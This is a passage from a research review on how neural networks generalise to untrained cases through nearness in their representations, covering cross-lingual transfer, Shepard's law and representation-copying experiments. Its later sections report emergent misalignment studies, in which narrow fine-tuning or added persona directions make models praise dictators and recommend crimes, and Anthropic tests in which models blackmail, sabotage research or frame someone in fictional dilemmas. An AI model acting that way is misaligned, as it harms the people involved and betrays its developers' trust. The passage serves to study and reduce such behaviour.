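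This disproves the claim that training and test inputs must share features, but not the weaker claim, which Mitchell and Bowers attribute to the psychologists McClelland and Plaut, that patterns of activity must overlap somewhere in the network. The network generalises because its shared weights process "wo fe wo" and "ga ti ga" in the same way, which makes their representations after those weights identical.

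Mitchell and Bowers accept that Marcus's argument still applies to networks without such constraints. Their networks succeeded because the researchers had worked out which changes should not matter and designed the networks to ignore them. But a network that treats all words alike can't learn a rule about one particular word. The approach is also harder to apply to a new breed of dog, because nobody can write down a simple substitution that turns a picture of a Brittany into one of a bulldog.

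Another solution is to build a comparison into the network. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, passed two pictures through the same encoder and let the network use only the distance between their representations. Two identical pictures always have a distance of zero, even if the network has never seen that picture before, so sameness is easy to recognise in new items. But the encoder still determines how different two new items appear.

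Campbell and Cohen trained this network to judge how similar shapes were in size and brightness. It learned faster than a standard network and generalised sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Unlike the standard network's encoder, its encoder represented size and brightness in directions at right angles. The task favoured the new network, because it required the calculation built into that network's design.

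A second experiment compared the network with one trained by standard contrastive learning, using pictures of four-sided figures. Each network had to find the odd one out among six figures. The network with the built-in comparison made errors more like those of people, who find regular figures easier, while the contrastive network's errors were more like those of baboons. A linear readout identified the exact type of figure more accurately from the contrastive network (92% against 86%), but the representation in the network with the built-in comparison explained more of the variation in how regular the figures were (89% against 68%).

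## Comparisons across languages: a task taught in one and tested in another

Some tasks apply to any language, just as a relation such as "longer than" applies to any pair of objects. People and places have names in every language, so a model that learns to pick out names in Spanish might also pick them out in Portuguese. To test this, researchers fine-tune a model on labelled examples in one language, the source, then test it on another, the target, in which it has seen no labelled examples. They call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

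Languages make a good natural experiment because a task's labels stay the same while the words and grammar change. Nine languages give 72 pairs of training and test languages, and linguists already know which languages are related. Researchers can measure how close two languages lie in a model's representations and check whether transfer works better between close ones. The test language is usually "unseen" only in that the model was given no labelled examples in it. Pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of unlabelled text, normally included that language.

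### Shepard's law

The idea that generalisation depends on nearness is older than today's networks. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that when people or animals learn something about one item, their tendency to apply it to another falls off exponentially with the distance between the two. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) gives the formula as

g = exp(−μd)

where d is the distance and μ sets how fast generalisation falls. If μ is 0.5, generalisation is 61% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and 14% at 4. Every extra unit of distance multiplies it by 0.61.

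Researchers measure the distance in a "psychological space", which they reconstruct from people's behaviour. They ask people how similar items are, or count how often people confuse them, and a program then arranges the items as points so that similar ones lie close together.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the law comes from. Suppose a bird has eaten one earthworm and finds another that looks slightly different. The first worm belongs to some region of edible things, but the bird doesn't know where that region lies or how big it is. If the items lie along a line, the two worms are a distance d apart and the region has length s, then the second worm is inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. With lengths of 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, the average probability is 71% at a distance of 0.5,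 42% at 1, 17% at 2 and 8% at 3. The curve is steep at first and then levels off, and some other assumptions about the lengths make it exactly exponential.

Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They told people that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and asked how likely the animal in another picture was to have it. The 390,819 judgments of this kind, together with 214,200 similarity judgments, supported the law on much richer material than earlier tests had used.

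The exact shape of the curve is less certain. The psychologist Nosofsky found that a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve fitted some human data better than an exponential one. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) reports curves closer to straight lines for an image network. The law also leaves out direction, although a readout can transfer perfectly between distant classes if the differences between them are parallel. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether distance predicts transfer in a language model.

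### Family trees in language models

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, applied Shepard's idea to whole languages. They ran 7,500 sentences in each of 38 Indo-European languages through 12 models from five families: BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, mT5 and Pythia. For each model, they picked a large set of random directions in the representation space and built a profile of each language by recording how strongly its words pointed along each direction. They measured the distance between two languages as the difference between their profiles, averaged over the model's layers. They then built a family tree for each model by repeatedly joining the closest languages or groups.

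The models' language trees reproduced much of a tree that other researchers had derived from the shared origins of words for 170 concepts. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the better models, kept the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages apart. Models grouped Hindi with Urdu, although the two use different scripts. But script had some influence, since Slavic languages written in Cyrillic formed a separate cluster from those written in the Latin alphabet. Several models also paired Greek with Welsh, which nobody has explained.

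Rakshit and colleagues had accuracy scores for eight of the models on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models whose trees were closer to the reference tree tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.81 when they compared the distances between languages in the two trees, and 0.79 when they compared the sequence of branches leading to each language. It was only 0.38, and not statistically significant, when they counted small groups that matched exactly. Placing languages in the right subfamily therefore seems to matter more than finding each one's closest relative.

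The measured correlation is 0.81, but with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.9. Training on more languages is also an obvious common cause. The multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa matched the reference tree better than the English versions with the same architecture, and the extra languages would probably improve XNLI scores whether or not the tree mattered. The researchers did not alter any model's representations to see whether accuracy changed, or check whether transfer fell off exponentially with distance.

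In two Pythia models, the match with the reference tree began to appear by the 100th training step, when a model can do very little. A close match is evidently easy to learn and can't be enough for transfer. The study also gives each model one score across all languages, so it does not show that a task learned in Spanish transfers better to Portuguese than to Hindi.

### Choosing the best source language

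Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared individual pairs of source and target languages on two tasks, labelling words by part of speech and finding names. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, separately on each source data set and tested them on every target. They then asked which method could have predicted the best sources.

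NN-Rank uses unlabelled text to rank the source-language data sets. It passes text in the target language and all the source languages through a model and takes the representations from the eighth layer. For every word or word fragment in the target text, it finds the five nearest ones in the source texts and gives a point to the data set that each came from. The data set with the most points ranks first. In one case, the neighbours of the French "probablement" were its equivalents in Italian, Catalan and Portuguese, and also the English "likely" and the Slovenian "verjetno", which look nothing like it.

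The rival method, LangRank, predicts the best sources from shared vocabulary, grammar, language family, geography and the size of the data sets. The table gives results for mBERT. A ranking score of 100 means a perfect top five. The last two columns show the model's average performance on the target after training on each of the five suggested sources.

| Task and choice of sources | NN-Rank, ranking score | LangRank, ranking score | NN-Rank, task score | LangRank, task score |
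|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes, largest data sets only | 62.9 | 36.5 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Word classes, all data sets | 44.5 | 9.0 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Names, largest data sets only | 47.9 | 28.6 | 60.8 | 57.5 |
| Names, all data sets | 44.1 | 25.9 | 59.6 | 57.1 |

Nearness in the model's representations predicted transfer better than LangRank, which combines facts about the languages, including their grammar, vocabulary and family. LangRank had learned from the results of older networks, but it still predicted less well after being retrained on mBERT's results. Because LangRank combines these facts, the comparison doesn't show whether grammar, vocabulary or family is the best predictor of the three. Earlier findings on vocabulary conflict. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that, in 2019, Pires and colleagues found no link between shared word fragments and transfer, while Wu and Dredze found a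 positive one.

A further test by Ebrahimi and colleagues suggests that the useful kind of nearness comes from the model's processing. When they used representations from the input layer instead of the eighth layer, mBERT's ranking score was 12.0 points lower for word classes and 10.5 points lower for names. Closeness in the input layer depends largely on shared word fragments.

NN-Rank also matches languages word by word. CLIP's failure on doodles showed that two domains can be close overall even when their classes are not aligned. An average distance between languages could hide the same problem, but a count of matching words is less likely to do so.

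Choosing sources by nearness still missed some good ones. NN-Rank did worse than LangRank on eight target data sets, in Korean, Latin, Armenian and Turkish. For seven of them, a Finnish data set was among the five best sources, but few of its words were near neighbours of the target's. NN-Rank also lost its advantage at finding names when the target text came from the Bible and the source texts did not, presumably because some of the distance then reflected subject and style.

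### The amount of text in pretraining

A language may be a poor source simply because the model was pretrained on little text in it. NN-Rank would probably rank such a language low, since a model that represents a language badly is unlikely to place its words near their equivalents. Ebrahimi and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for choosing a source, but it also means that their results do not separate the effect of nearness from the effect of pretraining.

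In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) argue that the amount of pretraining text matters more, at least in tasks that depend on word senses. In their main task, a model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "date" in "went for a date" and "marked this date on my calendar". Guessing would be right half the time. Languages differ in which senses share a word. The English "mole" and the Hindi "til" can both mean a mark on the skin, but "mole" can also mean a burrowing animal, while the other meaning of "til" is a sesame seed.

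In most tests, accuracy in a target language correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining text in that language. Its correlation with grammatical similarity between the source and target languages was weaker and less consistent. The two predictors also correlated with each other, so some of the apparent effect of similarity may have come from the amount of text.

Differences in the training examples had large effects too. Goworek and Dubossarsky fine-tuned XLM-R on 8,750 examples in one language and tested it on Hindi. Accuracy was 79.9% after training in English, 74.7% after German and 59.3% after French. None of these languages is closely related to Hindi, so relatedness can hardly explain the 20-point range. With the full French training set of about 46,000 examples, accuracy on Hindi rose to 78.8%. On one French test, the model trained on 8,750 English examples scored 84.1%, while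 the one trained on 8,750 French examples scored 73.7%. They suspect that the English examples were better made.

Fine-tuning on many languages had no special benefit. With the same number of training examples and no Hindi among them, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of languages scored 76.6% on Hindi, lower than one fine-tuned on English alone.

This is a serious objection to the simplest reading of the correlations, but it has limits. The correlation with pretraining text disappeared on one data set covering 13 languages, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They measured similarity between languages using a database of grammatical features, so they did not test nearness in the model's representations. More text in a language could also improve transfer by bringing its words closer to their equivalents in other languages, in which case the two explanations would be parts of the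 same one.

Goworek and Dubossarsky explain why some target languages are easier than others, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues rank the source languages for one target at a time. The amount of pretraining text in that target is the same for every source, so it can't explain why one source is better than another, although the amount of text in each source still could.

The type of task probably matters as well. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that grammatical tasks benefit more from similarity between languages, while tasks about meaning benefit more from pretraining. NN-Rank has a larger advantage on word classes than on names, which fits this suggestion, but two tasks are too few to confirm it.

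### Similarity of document structure

For some tasks, the similarity that matters for transfer may have little to do with language. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) trained models to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. They tested four models on abstracts in nine languages, covering all 72 pairs of different languages.

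The measure of structural similarity compared how often each label occurred, how long the sections were, where they began and how one followed another. It correlated weakly but fairly consistently with transfer, at 0.31 to 0.37 depending on the model, or about 10% to 14% of the variation. Linguistic similarity, which covered grammar, sounds, geography and family, had no consistent correlation with transfer. Japanese and Spanish abstracts had nearly the same structure, although the languages are unrelated.

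A model's performance in its own source language was a stronger predictor, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.86. After the researchers controlled for this, the correlation with overall structural similarity remained significant in only two of the four models. The correlation with similarity in how often each label occurred remained significant in three, more than for any other measure.

One reason may be that some source languages have few or no training examples of a label. The Russian abstracts had no background sentences, and the Chinese ones had four out of 24,649. A model trained only on Russian abstracts has no examples of that label, however close Russian is to the target language. This could also help explain why transfer was uneven. The language model Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.64 when it was trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but 0.45 the other way round. The score is an average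 over the five labels, so never using one of them could lower it by up to 0.2. Yamauchi and Katsurai attribute the unevenness mainly to differences between source languages. The distance between Japanese and Chinese can't explain it alone, because that distance is the same in both directions.

The abstracts for each language came from a single collection, so the differences in structure may partly reflect particular journals or medical fields. The 72 pairs are also not independent, since each language appears in 16 of them. An unusually hard language can influence many points at once, and the usual significance tests then overstate the evidence. Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge both problems.

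### Languages absent from pretraining

Correlations like these can help people choose a source language, whatever their cause. They can also count against a theory, as the Finnish data set counts against the idea that a good source must be near the target. But they can't show that bringing two languages closer in a model would improve transfer, because related languages also tend to share vocabulary, grammar, subject matter and plentiful text. Separating these factors requires an experiment that changes what the model trains on. It also helps to use languages that were missing from pretraining, so that the model can't already have learned about them.

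Goworek and Dubossarsky tried this with MuRIL, a model pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. They fine-tuned it on French, German or Chinese, none of which was in its pretraining, and in each case found substantial transfer to Hindi. A source language can therefore be useful even if pretraining left it out. Hindi was in the pretraining, though, so the test does not cover an unseen target. Accuracy was higher on Hindi than on English, although pretraining had included less Hindi text. The researchers attribute this to the related Indian languages, several of which share Hindi's script or vocabulary. If they are right, the result suggests that having related languages in pretraining matters more than the amount of text in the target language, but the Hindi and English tests may not have been equally hard.

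Mullov, Pham and Waibel (2024), in *Decoupled Vocabulary Learning Enables Zero-Shot Translation from Unseen Languages*, trained a translation network on talks in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and then used it to translate from languages it had never received as input. To make this possible, they took word vectors that a separate program had learned from text in each language, and used bilingual dictionaries to rotate and adjust them so that words with the same meaning lay close together. They kept the vectors fixed while the network trained. A sentence in Portuguese, one of the unseen languages, then reached the network as a series of vectors close to those of familiar Spanish or French words.

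The table gives scores for translations into English, from 0 to 100, based on their overlap with a human translation. The first column of scores is for an ordinary network without the aligned vectors. For the last column, the researchers trained the network further on human translations from the language being translated.

| Language | Ordinary network | Aligned vectors, language unseen | After training on the language |
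|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 34.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Dutch | 23.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| Bulgarian | 11.4 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| Russian | 11.0 | 42.4 | 48.5 |
| Arabic | 9.9 | 38.8 | 52.6 |
| Turkish | 16.1 | 32.5 | 48.2 |
| Korean | 11.1 | 25.1 | 39.1 |

The gap between the last two columns is a fairer measure than the raw scores, because some languages are harder to translate even with training. The gap is 2 points for Portuguese, 5 for Dutch, 6 for Russian, 9 for Bulgarian, and 14 to 16 for Arabic, Turkish and Korean, which are unrelated to any of the training languages. The Korean translations were barely intelligible, partly because of how the software split Korean text into words.

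Mullov and colleagues also varied the training languages, which makes this the closest of these studies to a causal test. They used a version of the network that was faster to train but slightly less accurate. Adding Russian, Ukrainian and Polish to the original five languages raised the score for Bulgarian, another Slavic language, from 45.7 to 50.5, while the score for Portuguese fell from 58.1 to 56.4. A general benefit from more data would not explain why one score rose and the other fell. Arabic, Turkish and Korean each gained about 2 points, so more variety in the training languages may help a little even when the added languages are unrelated to the one tested.

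Networks needed few training languages when one of them was closely related to the test language. A network trained only on translations from Spanish into English scored 54.7 on Portuguese, less than 4 points below the network trained on all five languages, but only 21.6 on Korean.

These experiments varied which related languages were in training. Related languages differ from other languages in several ways, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of nearness in the network. The network also had some information about the new languages. The dictionaries specified where each word belonged, much as descriptions do for unseen animals, and the word vectors had come from large amounts of text. But the network had never received sentences in the new languages, with their own word order and grammar.

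Training on sentences without human translations removed much of the remaining difference. Mullov and colleagues had the network translate Turkish talks, trained it on its own output and repeated the process several times. The score for Turkish rose from 32.5 to 44.5, compared with 48.2 for training on human translations. For Korean, it rose from 25.1 to 33.6, compared with 39.1.

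## Interventions on what language models carry to untrained cases

Most of the evidence from languages is correlational. Researchers can test for causation by changing a model's internal activity or its training and checking whether its answers to untrained cases change.

### Extending a new property to the members of a category

People who learn that birds have some hormone usually assume that robins have it too. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people are less sure about penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds. Sloman suggested that people judge by resemblance instead of consulting a stored hierarchy of categories.

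Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested how similarity affects the properties that language models infer. They asked the models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The made-up word kept the models from relying on facts they had learned. The right answer is yes for members of the category and no for everything else. For each category, half of the non-members tested were the most similar to it and half were the least similar.

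The main measure of resemblance came from people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. On this measure, bees resemble birds (0.92) more than penguins do (0.82).

The four small models, from 2023 and 2024, answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly. They were more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar, for both members and non-members, but membership mattered more. On average, the models favoured yes for most groups of members, including dissimilar ones, and only Llama 3 8B favoured it for similar non-members. Resemblance explained many of the errors, such as extending a property to a similar non-member or withholding it from an atypical member.

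Resemblance is symmetric, but membership isn't, since robins are a kind of bird and not the reverse. Reversing the two nouns changed the models' answers from yes to no for only 24% to 49% of the related pairs. However, answering yes to the reversed question can be reasonable, because people also generalise from robins to birds.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the models made this judgment. The method copies part of a model's internal activity on one question, such as one about birds and robins (yes), into its activity on another, such as one about birds and orchids (no). If that part carries the judgment about membership, the answer about orchids should change to yes.

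The relevant part of a representation may be a direction that combines many of its numbers. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, (5, 3) for robins and (2, 4) for orchids, and the model outputs yes when the first is larger than the second. The method rotates the space so that the numbers' difference and sum become separate coordinates. Copying only the difference from robins to orchids turns (2, 4) into (4, 2), which changes the answer from no to yes and leaves the sum at 6. In the real models, the researchers used 3,000 questions to learn which rotation and coordinates to use, and tested the method on the rest.

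The last two columns of the table show how often copying produced the answer consistent with category membership. In the conflicting pairs, the members were dissimilar to their category and the non-members were similar to it.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correlation of "yes" with resemblance | Copying works, all kinds of pair (%) | Copying works, conflicting pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 0.59 | 80 | 63 |
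| Mistral 7B | 80 | 0.62 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0.68 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 0.65 | 85 | 67 |

As a control, the researchers trained the method to make the models favour the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no. This always worked less well, so the method could not simply produce whatever answer it was trained to produce. With a second measure of resemblance, based on how people use words in text, the drop on conflicting pairs was only 3 to 5 points.

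Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle membership with resemblance. Part of the drop comes from the models' own mistakes, because if a model treats bees as birds, copying its activity passes on the wrong answer. The experiment shows that the copied activity helps to decide the answer. But it does not establish that nearness in the models' own representations caused the errors, because the researchers did not change how similar two categories were inside a model, and both measures of resemblance came from outside the four models.

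### Teaching a model about new cities

Copying activity tests how a finished model uses what it has learned, whereas Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied how a model learns something new. Park trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code and the models never received its coordinates, yet a linear readout could recover the coordinates from the models' representations.

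One model learned all seven of Park's tasks. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task that included them, along with some of the original data and a small set of examples from several tasks. Park wanted to see whether the model could then use the new cities in the other tasks. It already knew those tasks and was now learning about the cities, so it mainly lacked practice in combining them, as CLIP did with sketches of withheld classes.

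Fine-tuning on angles improved the model's answers to questions about the new cities in all the tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

Fine-tuning on distances also interfered with other tasks. Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to work as well as the better of its two tasks alone. The pairs that did clearly worse than expected all included distances. When Park fitted a readout to the coordinates of old cities and applied it to the new ones, the errors were nearly ten times larger if fine-tuning had included distances. The model had represented the new cities away from its map of the old ones. A model trained on the new cities from the start located them as well as any other city, so their position in the ocean does not explain the separation.

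Models trained only on distances had representations with low centred kernel alignment (CKA) similarity to those of models trained on other single tasks. Across pairs of tasks, CKA similarity partly predicted how well fine-tuning on one task carried over to the other. Park calls the findings correlational, since no experiment raised the similarity to see whether transfer improved. Adding the distance task clearly did harm, but it was the only task of its kind, so its unusual representation may not be the reason.

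### Identical training, different representations

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, changed the representations by pretraining 278 small transformers on the same data about 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They then fine-tuned each model to find the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups, and answers within 10 degrees counted as correct.

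The models' losses at the end of pretraining were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 scored at most 20.5%, a threshold set just above what a model could score without relating the two groups. Neither loss nor ordinary test accuracy identified the successful models. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 30% on the mixed questions, and the median ordinary test accuracy, measured on new questions within a single group, was 89%.

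Chance during fine-tuning mattered much less than chance during pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models accounted for about 74% of the variation.

To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates inside the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they gave each city the coordinates of some other city, accuracy stayed at 17%. The improvement therefore depended on the cities being arranged correctly, not just on each city having a consistent marker.

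The next experiment used a representation that a model had learned for itself. The researchers used one of the best models as a teacher and continued pretraining a poor one, adding a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two models' representations at the fifth layer. They kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor model to reproduce the teacher's predictions instead of its representations. The table gives percentage accuracy on mixed questions.

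| Treatment | First poor model | Second poor model | Model pretrained on the groups separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Copying the teacher's representations | 28.0 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

Copying the teacher's predictions brought the poor models' outputs closer to the teacher's but did not help them generalise. Even before copying, the first two poor models each agreed with the teacher on the most likely next character 81% of the time. Models can evidently behave similarly on their training data and still differ greatly in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

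The pretraining of the model in the last column did not cover relations between cities in the Americas and cities elsewhere, so the model formed two separate maps. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on models of this kind passed the 20.5% threshold. The researchers also tried to supply the missing relations after pretraining by training such models on the seven original tasks with cities from both groups, but none of 25 runs passed. Copying the representation of a teacher model whose pretraining had mixed the groups did work. The links between the groups still had to be in some model's training data, but timing also mattered, since the same kind of data helped little when it was added after pretraining.

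Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of small language models that includes ten versions of the same size trained from different random starts. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They also trained the models to answer which country 240 of the people lived in, then tested them on the same question for the other 160. The weakest of the versions with 160 million weights scored 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.3% when they also copied a better version's representation at a late layer. Tying the weak version to its own original representation at that layer gave only 25.6%. Copying from an early layer did no better than this control.

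These experiments are the strongest evidence in this section that representations affect generalisation, but they don't show that nearness is the reason. The researchers measured several features of the 278 models' maps, including the distance between the centres of the two groups of cities. None correlated with accuracy on mixed questions at more than 0.16 in absolute value. A better predictor was whether a linear readout could extract the new task's answer before any fine-tuning. This correlated at 0.32 with results after ordinary fine-tuning and at 0.64 with results after fine-tuning that limited changes to the representation.

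Most of the poor models fitted the fine-tuning examples by reshaping their representations when there was no limit on changes. Under the limit, accuracy on questions within a group ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that did well on these questions also tended to do well on mixed ones.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the topic of its examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to questions with no obvious connection to the examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If nearness is involved, it must be nearness in something other than topic.

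In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a common direction in the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in its representation came from the description.

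For each of four topics, including code and sport, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. The sets for different topics overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. This overlap is related to parallelism, since the change from a careful to a reckless speaker involves some of the same directions across topics.

Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout a narrow fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. Stronger additions raised the rate, but adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

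The first result has a serious weakness, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples. The removal may therefore have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other cases. The second result avoids this problem, but it shows only that the directions can produce misaligned answers, not that fine-tuning normally works through them. All the measurements also come from a single model, which did not reproduce one part of the original finding. Betley and colleagues found much less misalignment when they presented the insecure code as teaching material, but in Nadaf's runs the rate was 4.5% to 8.0% with that framing and 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

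Some evidence suggests that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful example share computation as well as directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared such models and found that attention heads at the same three locations mattered in each. On fixed responses, the activity of these heads in one model could partly substitute for their activity in another.

Nearness between particular prompts may also affect what fine-tuning carries over to untrained cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activity on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more similar when the representations of the two kinds of prompt overlapped more at the last word or word fragment. This correlation is what one would expect if training spread to nearby cases, but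 the researchers did not move any prompts closer together to test whether nearness was the cause.

Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of harmful training data over four topics increased broad misalignment, and that neither merging separately trained models nor training on varied but harmless data explained the full increase. Seeing a few examples from each of several topics may help the model learn what the examples have in common.

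### Training on cases unlike the test

Developers would like good behaviour to spread widely, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22% of the time.

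The table shows the effect of fine-tuning it on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misaligned actions in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the misaligned action | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | 30 | 3 |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 | about 1 |
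| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

In the advice data, the model only advised users who faced a dilemma, whereas in the test it faced a dilemma itself and had to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two released models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

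These results count against the strong claim that training must cover every kind of case. They also show that covering the test cases can produce a good score without improving behaviour elsewhere. The reasons for acting that the examples taught seem to have mattered more than coverage. When the researchers didn't rewrite the advice to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. The kinds of dilemma were the same in both cases, so resemblance to the test can't explain the difference. Similarly, the networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained on letter substitutions handled new orders only when their training data showed each step.

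Kutasov and colleagues measured the models' behaviour but not their representations. The advice and the test look different to people, but the model may represent both as conflicts between a goal and a rule, which could place them close together. Another possibility is that training changes the character the model adopts. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its earlier training was tied to the Claude character. The company's results with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also fit this explanation. Together with documents about the constitution, the stories cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although they were not about blackmail.

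Alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, does not typically have such wide effects. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that this training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment in an account of research plans, not an experimental result, but it comes from the same company that had reported the success with advice seven months earlier.

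## What surveys of finished models and their training data show

The experiments on Claude compared a few versions of one model. A survey instead examines many finished models, or their training data, for properties that accompany success on new classes. Surveys cover far more models and pictures than an intervention can, but the models usually differ in several ways at once, so a property that predicts success may not cause it.

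### Equal accuracy on familiar classes, unequal accuracy on new ones

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks from five families on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the training method, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of its training pictures and 88% to 95% of new pictures from the same classes. They then kept each encoder fixed and fitted a linear readout to labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. The test therefore measures how well an encoder separates classes missing from its training, not whether a boundary learned from the CIFAR-10 classes still works on them.

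Networks that were almost equally accurate on the old classes differed greatly in accuracy on the new ones, and accuracy on the old classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor. Two geometric measures of the old classes, effective dimension and effective utility, had strong positive correlations with accuracy on the new classes across architectures, network sizes and training methods.

Both measures come from asking how much of a representation one can throw away before the classes run together. Each class forms a cloud of points in the network's last layer before the readout. One projects the clouds onto a few randomly chosen directions and checks whether a flat boundary still separates them. Let N be the smallest number of directions at which this works at least half the time. For P classes,

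N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the pictures of one class vary. The calculation gives most weight to the points that matter for placing a boundary. R is the effective radius, the size of a class's cloud of points relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Ψ is the effective utility, a number from 0 to 1 that makes the two sides of the equation equal.

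If further training shrinks the clouds from a radius of 0.5 to 0.1, the term 1 + 1/R² rises from 5 to 101. If D stays the same, and N does too because the classes were already so easy to separate, the utility Ψ must fall to about a twentieth of its former value. A low utility is a sign that the network has compressed each class without making the classes easier to tell apart.

Chou and colleagues think such networks rely on too few features, including shortcuts such as the grass around cows, which help little with a new set of classes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by directly changing the dimension of a network's classes.

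The measures are useful only for comparing networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because networks with random weights have a very high effective dimension but generalise badly. When the test pictures were blurred or otherwise corrupted versions of the ten original classes, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

### The test on ImageNet models

The researchers then tested 20 architectures from a public library, each with two sets of weights trained on ImageNet. The second set, v2, always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted that whichever set had both the higher dimension and the higher utility would do better on nine other collections, including flowers, aircraft and skin lesions. As before, they fitted a new readout for each collection. The table gives the percentage accuracy for three of the architectures.

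| Architecture and weights | D | Ψ | ImageNet | Flowers | Aircraft | Correct predictions, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
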